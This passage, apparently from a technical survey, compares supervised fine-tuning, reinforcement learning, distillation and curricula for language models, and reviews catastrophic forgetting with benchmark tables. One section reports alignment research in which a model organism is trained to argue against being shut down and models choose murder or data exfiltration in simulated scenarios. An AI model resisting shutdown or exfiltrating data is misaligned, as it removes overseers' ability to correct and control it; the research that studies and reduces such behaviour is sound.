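Because the priming examples came from the same game as the test, Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general material. They used a language model to find documents in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, that displayed the four habits, and others that hardly displayed them. The same model rewrote both sets as questions followed by reasoning and an answer, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. They then continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other before RL on Countdown.

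After RL, the version trained on the habit-rich documents performed about as well as Qwen, while the control version improved only a little. Both sets of documents had the same format and rewriter, so neither the format nor the rewriter explains the gap. Similarly, in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with rewriting rules, RL discovered shortcuts only if pretraining had contained enough consecutive contractions. In both experiments, a modest change to what the model had seen before RL determined how much it gained from the same reward.

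### RL with and without earlier SFT on CL-bench

*Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, September 2026) makes a comparison on a more practical task and with a larger model. It uses CL-bench, whose 1,899 tasks require a model to learn rules, facts or procedures from a long document and apply them. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. The starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters. Its score of 88.4% on a set of recent competition mathematics problems shows that it had already been trained well beyond pretraining.

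The team collected 3,515 public documents, such as court opinions and technical standards. A language model changed the names and numbers in them to make questions about them harder to answer from memory. It then wrote the questions, along with checklists of requirements for the answers. A teacher with 2.4 trillion parameters answered each question with and without the document. The team kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60% of the requirements with the document and at most 30% without it. This left 9,625 examples for SFT. RL used the same questions and rewarded each answer with the share of requirements it met, as judged by another language model.

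| Training | CL-bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7% |
| RL | 16.9% |
| SFT | 22.8% |
| SFT, then RL | 24.6% |

Starting from the same model, SFT gained nearly three times as much as RL. RL after SFT ended 7.7 points higher than RL alone. The AllSpark Team suggest, only as an intuitive explanation, that after SFT the model occasionally meets most of a task's requirements, which makes the reward informative.

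The scores only partly support it. RL added 3.2 points to the original model but 1.8 to the fine-tuned one, and with 1,899 tasks, the smaller gain could be due to chance. After SFT on another teacher's answers, which had helped less, RL added 4.7 points. The reward also gave partial credit, so the original model's rollouts probably did earn different scores, which would put it in a much better position than a model whose rollouts all fail.

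The benchmark also magnifies small improvements. If a model meets each of a task's ten requirements 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten about 14% of the time. Raising the rate for each requirement to 87% raises the rate for all ten to about 25%. SFT may therefore have made the model more reliable at many things it could already do, and we can't tell from single-attempt scores whether it did this or added a new behavior.

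RL also reversed part of SFT's gains on other tasks. SFT had raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 47.4% to 63.8%, but RL then lowered it to 51.8%. On a test of graduate-level science, however, RL raised the score by another 2 points.

#### When the checker can't read the answer

Demonstrations can also help a model that already solves the task but fails the automatic check. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on runs with one or a few processors, recommends SFT first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Verma's first checks for a run stuck at zero include the program that extracts the final answer and the reward for format. If the program misses correct answers because of their format, a few examples of the expected format may be enough to get RL started.

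### Teacher examples between rounds of RL

Developers who use SFT only once, before RL, have to choose the demonstrations in advance, but the most useful examples may change as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) therefore alternates short rounds of SFT and RL. Each round has three steps.

1. The current model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers repeat this with three random seeds. They sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs, on average, to produce a correct answer. "Frontier" problems take between 33 and 256 attempts, and "beyond" problems remain unsolved after 256.
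2. A teacher model writes solutions to a few frontier and beyond problems, preferably the easier ones in each group, and the current model trains on them with SFT. The teacher's prompt asks it to justify each step, check its work halfway through, consider another method and confirm that the argument is consistent.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a selected range of difficulty. The range usually includes problems that the model can sometimes solve, because a group in which every rollout fails provides no signal.

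Cai and colleagues used 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round, and each model received between 60 and 103 over three rounds, compared with 800,000 examples for DeepSeek's distilled models. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of which had already been trained beyond pretraining. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Curriculum |
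|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The five starting models left a total of 538 test questions unsolved after 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and stopped solving 38 others. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that DAPO lost more than twice as many questions as it gained.

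#### What the teacher's examples contributed

The teacher's solutions covered only a small part of what the models learned to solve. In the first round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 25 solutions, 15 of them to beyond problems, and was then trained with GRPO only on beyond problems. The number of beyond problems in the training set fell from 113 to 41, and the number of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 141 to 1,070, out of 1,948. The training must have changed something general about how the model answers, since it had not practiced most of these problems.

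A reasoning habit could account for this, as in Countdown, because the teacher's prompt asked for checks and alternative methods, but so could a simpler change. Qwen3-8B initially solved only 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. Yet Chen and colleagues, in their work on MInTRL, found that Qwen3-4B, a model half its size from the same family, solved 17.4% in a single attempt on average. A tight limit on answer length, or a format the checker couldn't read, might explain the larger model's low score. Ordinary GRPO raised that score to 36.7% without demonstrations, slightly more than the curriculum did.

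Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's examples without RL, or selecting problems by difficulty without the teacher. Their results therefore show that a curriculum with very few demonstrations can raise pass@256, but not how much of the gain came from the demonstrations. The best evidence that the curriculum adds something to RL comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average pass@256 fell by 15 points with ordinary GRPO and rose by 7 with the curriculum.

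### Corrections within the model's own answers

In MInTRL, a second model corrects answers as the trained model writes them. It reviews a mathematics answer after every 512 tokens, up to four times. If it finds a mistake, it replaces everything from the first faulty step onward with up to 64 tokens of its own. For each prompt, the trained model writes eight answers with this help and eight without it.

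Only the final answer determines the reward, so a bad correction is rewarded only if the model recovers from it. Ordinary GRPO would have to adjust for the passages that the model didn't write, and these adjustments can become unstable over a long answer. Chen and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the eight unassisted answers from each answer's reward, and train the model so that the change in the answer's log-probability matches the difference. The corrections stop after 200 of the 500 training steps, and the remaining steps use ordinary RL.

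#### Answers a model can sample and answers it can learn from

Chen and colleagues set two thresholds for the probability of a correct answer. The model can find answers above the higher one within its rollout budget, and it can learn reliably from answers above the lower one. Help is most useful for answers between the two, which the model can learn from but would rarely find alone.

Suppose the sampling threshold is one in 1,000 and the learning threshold is one in 100,000. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of at least 0.1, each token the helper supplies can expose answers up to ten times rarer. With two supplied tokens, all the newly exposed answers are still learnable. With three tokens, some may have a probability as low as one in a million, which is too rare to learn.

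The two thresholds are assumptions, and they would be hard to measure as Chen and colleagues define them. They apply to the probability of an exact string, which is negligible for almost any long answer. The lower limit also needs an explanation, because SFT pushes hardest on the tokens a model is least likely to write. Perhaps training on very unfamiliar text disrupts the model's other behavior, or leads it to start arguments it can't finish.

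Chen and colleagues varied the number and length of the corrections and found the highest accuracy when the helper wrote about 2% to 4% of the tokens. When it wrote much more, accuracy was lower than in a run with no corrections.

#### Results for a weaker and a stronger student

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using a separately tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the helper. They compared MInTRL with GRPO, on-policy distillation, and SFT on the helper's complete answers followed by GRPO. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, averaged over three mathematics and three code benchmarks.

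| Training | 1.7B, mathematics | 1.7B, code | 4B, mathematics | 4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 40.4% | 14.8% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | 17.7% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 21.8% | 47.8% | 40.5% | 58.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 25.2% | 59.9% | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| MInTRL | 35.5% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 72.6% |

In mathematics, the smaller model gained much more from outside help. SFT before GRPO raised its accuracy by 7.5 points over GRPO alone, and MInTRL doubled it. With GRPO alone, the larger model scored higher than the helper, which reached 43.1%. SFT before GRPO slightly lowered the larger model's accuracy, and MInTRL added only 3 points. This fits the sampling argument, since a model that can find enough correct answers itself benefits less from help in finding them. In code, however, the larger model gained 5 points from earlier SFT.

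Early in training, the smaller model earned clearly more reward with the helper than without it, but the gap shrank toward zero as the model came to need the helper less. On code problems, it also used "wait", "actually" and "maybe" near the start of its answers far more often than when trained with ordinary RL (GRPO). Hu and colleagues had found that such words remained rare in models trained with RL alone.

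The helper can be the same model, which can write better text when its prompt contains more information, as in Constitutional AI. In another experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers and then corrected them using an outline of the solution that it had not seen before. Its average mathematics accuracy reached 52.3%, compared with 47.3% after GRPO. The outline still came from outside, so the model did not discover the solutions entirely by itself.

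MInTRL kept its lead over GRPO at up to 32 attempts per problem. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show whether MInTRL also extended what the models could solve, because base models often overtake RL-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

### The place of on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation lies between SFT and RL. Because the teacher scores every possible next token, it gives much denser feedback than a single reward for the whole answer, as Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*. But it gives this feedback only at points in text the student wrote. In the six-choice example, every rollout would provide feedback on the first choice, even if the student got it wrong. At first, only one rollout in ten would reach the second choice with the first one right, and only one in 100,000 would reach the sixth with the first five right.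 As the student learned the first choice, more rollouts would reach the second correctly, so it could learn all six in order. SFT trains on all six from the start, while RL with a pass-or-fail reward learns nothing until one rollout gets them all right.

Some versions of on-policy distillation are less helpful for rare behaviors. To save computation, developers often compare the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student wrote, so the student gets no direct push toward a token it almost never samples. Even when the loss covers every possible token, the usual reverse KL loss barely raises the probability of a token to which the student gives negligible probability, as Tang and Yang found with new facts.

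Imitating the teacher one token at a time can also lower the student's chance of success, because the student has to finish the answer itself. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* for a small move toward the teacher's preferences at a single step. Suppose a student solves a problem 40% of the time with its usual method but only 5% of the time with the teacher's more advanced one, because it makes mistakes in the later steps. Choosing the advanced method more often lowers the student's accuracy until it learns to complete those steps. The paper therefore gives more weight to the teacher's corrections when they agree with the outcome of the student's answer. This raised average mathematics accuracy over standard on-policy distillation by 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and by 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

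## Where imitation of a stronger model fails

SFT makes demonstrated text more likely, but the student doesn't necessarily acquire the ability that produced the text. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 questions, each about the date of a different event. Training pushes the student toward the same confident sentence pattern 1,000 times, but toward each date only once. The student can learn to sound like the teacher on any question about dates without learning the date of any event outside the training data.

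### Style without accuracy

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before fine-tuning. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

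The models' factual accuracy did not improve in the same way. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22% | 27% |

The targeted examples closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining and that improving base models would help more than further imitation. They also warned that training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

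Distillation from reasoning models has since shown that imitation can improve much more than style. Hu and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter base model far more accurate on competition problems by fine-tuning it on just 920 solutions by R1. One likely reason is that R1's solutions show the working, which a student can apply to new problems, while a short factual answer gives no method for finding other facts. The student was also larger and much stronger before training than Gudibande and colleagues' students, so the result is compatible with their emphasis on the base model. But it contradicts their broader view that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little to a model's capabilities, at least if capability means accuracy on competition problems.

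### When the teacher is too far from the student

A stronger teacher or a more detailed solution can be worse for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, 2025) fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. They compared long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They separately compared ordinary solutions by a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those by a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

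| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Long solutions helped the Qwen students with at least 7 billion parameters and harmed the smaller ones. For the Llama students, the effect also changed from harm to help between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller differences are unreliable because each model answered each question only once and AIME 2024 has 30 questions. For the 3-billion-parameter student, two AIME questions account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point difference between long and short solutions.

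Length could matter because errors accumulate. A student that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes completes a 20-step solution 82% of the time but a 200-step solution only 13% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would complete the long solution 82% of the time. Li and colleagues instead suggest that small students lack mathematical knowledge, since a mathematics-specialized 1.5-billion-parameter model had less trouble with long solutions than a general one. Both explanations may be partly right.

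Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter student reached 45.9%. This fits the idea behind MInTRL that some correct text is too unfamiliar for a model to learn from reliably, although a few long solutions still helped.

#### The best teacher on CL-bench

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team had three teacher models answer the same questions about long documents, then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each teacher's answers. The copy trained on the strongest teacher's answers performed the worst of the three.

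| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's median reasoning length | Student's median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 tokens | 4,109 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 tokens | 7,626 tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 tokens | 2,936 tokens |

The teacher's reasoning may have been too short in this case. Kimi-K3 can solve the tasks with brief reasoning, but its student copied the short reasoning without acquiring the skill. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbor who helps install a doorbell and gruffly deflects personal questions. The user asked whether the neighbor had a spare screw at his house. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, gave practical advice and missed the rule about personal questions. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T reasoned for 408 tokens, checked each rule and followed this one.

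Another experiment supports this explanation. When the team trained the best student further using RL with a penalty for long reasoning, its median reasoning length fell to 4,012 tokens and its score fell to 20.9%. But the best teacher is from the same Qwen family as the student, so its text may have been more similar to the student's own. The team did not test these explanations separately.

The choice of teacher mattered less after ordinary RL, when the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 24.5% and 24.6%. On a related benchmark with everyday documents, however, GLM-5.2's student still scored lower, with 9.1% compared with 13.8% for Qwen3.8-2.4T's student.

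### Damage to existing abilities

GLM-5.2's student also became worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks requirements such as length and format, fell from 94.2% to 88.8%, and its score on the harder AdvancedIF fell from 59.6% to 50.6%. Qwen3.8-2.4T's student improved on both. Training on a teacher's answers can therefore make a student better at the target task but worse at other tasks, and the harm depends on which teacher is used.

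In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied this problem with behaviors that matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to give weight to animal suffering, using advice questions about subjects such as food and pest control. In a separate experiment, they trained it to argue against being shut down on the grounds that it would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. Researchers deliberately train unwanted traits like this one into models, called model organisms, to study how the traits arise and whether tests detect them.

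For each behavior, de la Fuente and Conmy started with answers by GPT-4.1 and had different models rewrite them to make the reasons more explicit. The choice of rewriter affected the student's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The student scored about 73% to 74% before this training, 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 67% to 69% after training on rewrites by itself or a larger Qwen model. Since the larger Qwen model's rewrites lowered accuracy as little as the student's own, wording familiar to the student probably mattered more than the rewriter's ability.

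GPT-4.1's rewrites did produce stronger target behavior than the student's own rewrites. The damage also varied across tests. In the animal-welfare experiment, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not clearly differ between rewriters.

#### Replay of the student's own answers

The larger experiment trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus, with reasoning, that applied a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of question. This philosophy is meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior. The test measured how often the model chose murder and how often it chose exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, in simulated scenarios. The table gives the average of the two rates. "Replay" means 2,956 answers that Qwen3-32B wrote itself to unrelated, general prompts.

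| Training | GPQA Diamond | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48.0% | about 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers based on the philosophy | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's answers mixed with replay | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's answers, then replay | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Training on Claude's answers nearly eliminated the harmful actions but lowered GPQA accuracy by 22 points. Including replay data from the start, as about 23% of the examples, prevented roughly nine-tenths of that loss and kept most of the behavioral change. Training on replay data after the other training restored the accuracy but erased the behavioral change. Some of these results come from different evaluation sessions, so small differences between them mean little.

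It also mattered who wrote the replay answers. When de la Fuente and Conmy replaced Qwen's replay answers with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts, the student scored only 38.9% on GPQA. This was a single run with one outside model, but it suggests that extra general examples were not enough and that the student needed to train on text like its own.

Much of the GPQA loss came from answers that never reached a conclusion. After full-parameter fine-tuning on Claude's answers, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of the questions, down from 98%. Longer answers would not have solved this, because the model's score levelled off well before the 20,000-token limit. It was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

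The starting model already avoided the harmful action in more than half of the runs. By that measure, SFT made an existing behavior reliable, although the philosophical reasoning behind it may have been rare before training. Further training also weakened the behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy took a published model that other researchers had trained in the same way and trained it further on harmless, unrelated answers. At its worst point, it had lost 88% of the reduction in harmful actions. A version first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy lost 39%. Each figure comes from one run.

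### Why on-policy RL forgets less

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and tool use, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that performed equally well on the new task. GRPO, run without a KL penalty, barely changed scores on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered them substantially, especially after training on mathematics.

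Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting between SFT and RL to how far each moves the model's answers on the new task. They tested this with a small image classifier trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. RL could keep the correct labels the network was already most likely to produce, while SFT trained it to match an arbitrary choice among the correct labels. The KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this classifier and 71% in the language models.

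SFT could cause even less forgetting than RL if the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original output. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused about as much forgetting as RL, so the training text matters more than the algorithm. In the science task, on-policy training on only correct answers behaved like GRPO, while training on both correct and incorrect answers from other models behaved like SFT. Learning from mistakes is therefore not the main reason RL causes less forgetting.

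#### The cost of reaching unlikely text

The theory behind this result also implies a limit on it. Under simplifying conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the distribution that has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that produce only correct answers. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Its divergence from the starting model is −log s, where s is the starting model's success rate.

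Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time, in many different ways. The nearest fully correct distribution is then 2.3 nats away in KL divergence. If SFT instead teaches the model to always give one correct answer that originally had a probability of one in a million, the distance is 13.8 nats. But if *all* correct answers together have a probability of one in a million, every fully correct distribution is at least 13.8 nats away. RL's advantage therefore comes from having nearby solutions to choose from, and there may be none for a behavior that the model almost never produces.

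The inverse-probability weight also explains how SFT can damage a model. It lets SFT push hard toward text even when the model gives that text a very low probability, and such updates can move the model furthest. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, makes this connection and reports severe forgetting when SFT replaced RL.

De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with Claude's answers offers more direct evidence. They removed from the SFT loss the 5% of Claude's tokens to which Qwen3-32B assigned the lowest probability. GPQA accuracy rose from 48.0% to 63.3%, while harmful actions stayed at 4.3%. A small share of very unlikely tokens had therefore caused much of the damage, at least when training updated only a small set of added parameters. When training updated all parameters, the same change raised accuracy by only 6 points. Removing these tokens would also fail for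 a behavior that depends on them, because the model would no longer be trained to produce them.

#### Tests from 2026

Later studies support the basic comparison but complicate the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. SFT learned faster but did more damage to the model's circuits, the groups of internal components that work together on a task. KL divergence in the output did not fully predict forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw little change, so the penalty is probably not what protects earlier abilities.

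*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that models' safety and helpfulness scores also fell as fine-tuning moved them further from their starting points, although larger models' scores fell less.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, challenge the idea that RL naturally resists forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets, which models may have seen in pretraining, or very narrow tasks. They chose five recent tasks on which the starting model did poorly, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and trained vision-language models on them in sequence. Both SFT and RL caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

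Luo and colleagues point out that the usual penalty measures change on the new task, while forgetting happens on the old ones. They prove that the average reward on an old task can fall by at most

B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the *old* task. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of 1,000 tokens and a D of only 0.0001 nats, the bound still allows a drop of 22 percentage points. It doesn't predict a drop of that size, but it shows that little movement on the new task is no guarantee for the old one.

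Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues. On unfamiliar tasks with low starting accuracy, even the nearest correct solution may be far from the base model, so RL has less of an advantage. This matters for rare behaviors because most evidence that RL causes less forgetting comes from tasks on which the model already had some success.

Making demonstrations more familiar to the student can reduce the forgetting that SFT causes. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning, a later method by Shenfeld and colleagues. The student writes answers without seeing a demonstration, and a teacher that sees the demonstration guides those answers. The method reduces forgetting, but it still needs the demonstration.

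### Behavior that nobody has demonstrated

SFT needs examples, and its loss doesn't reward outputs that are better than the examples. The loss is lowest when the student reproduces the demonstrations in their original proportions, including any mistakes. If a student uses a better method than its teacher's, SFT trains it back toward the teacher's method.

On CL-bench, none of the three students outscored its teacher after SFT, but the two that then went through RL both did. The reward could favor answers that met more requirements than the teacher's, which imitation alone could not do.

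A student can still generalize beyond its training examples. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When the training solutions also included a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%, although the data contained no boxed answers outside mathematics. An unrelated neutral sentence raised the rate to 62.5%, so the wording did not explain the whole increase. The researchers could not identify why the neutral sentence had this effect.

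A description can replace some demonstrations, but only if its author already knows what the model should do. For an unproved theorem, nobody can write the proof or describe its decisive step. Demonstrations of other proofs may make the model more likely to produce useful steps, but search or RL still has to find a combination of steps that a proof checker accepts.
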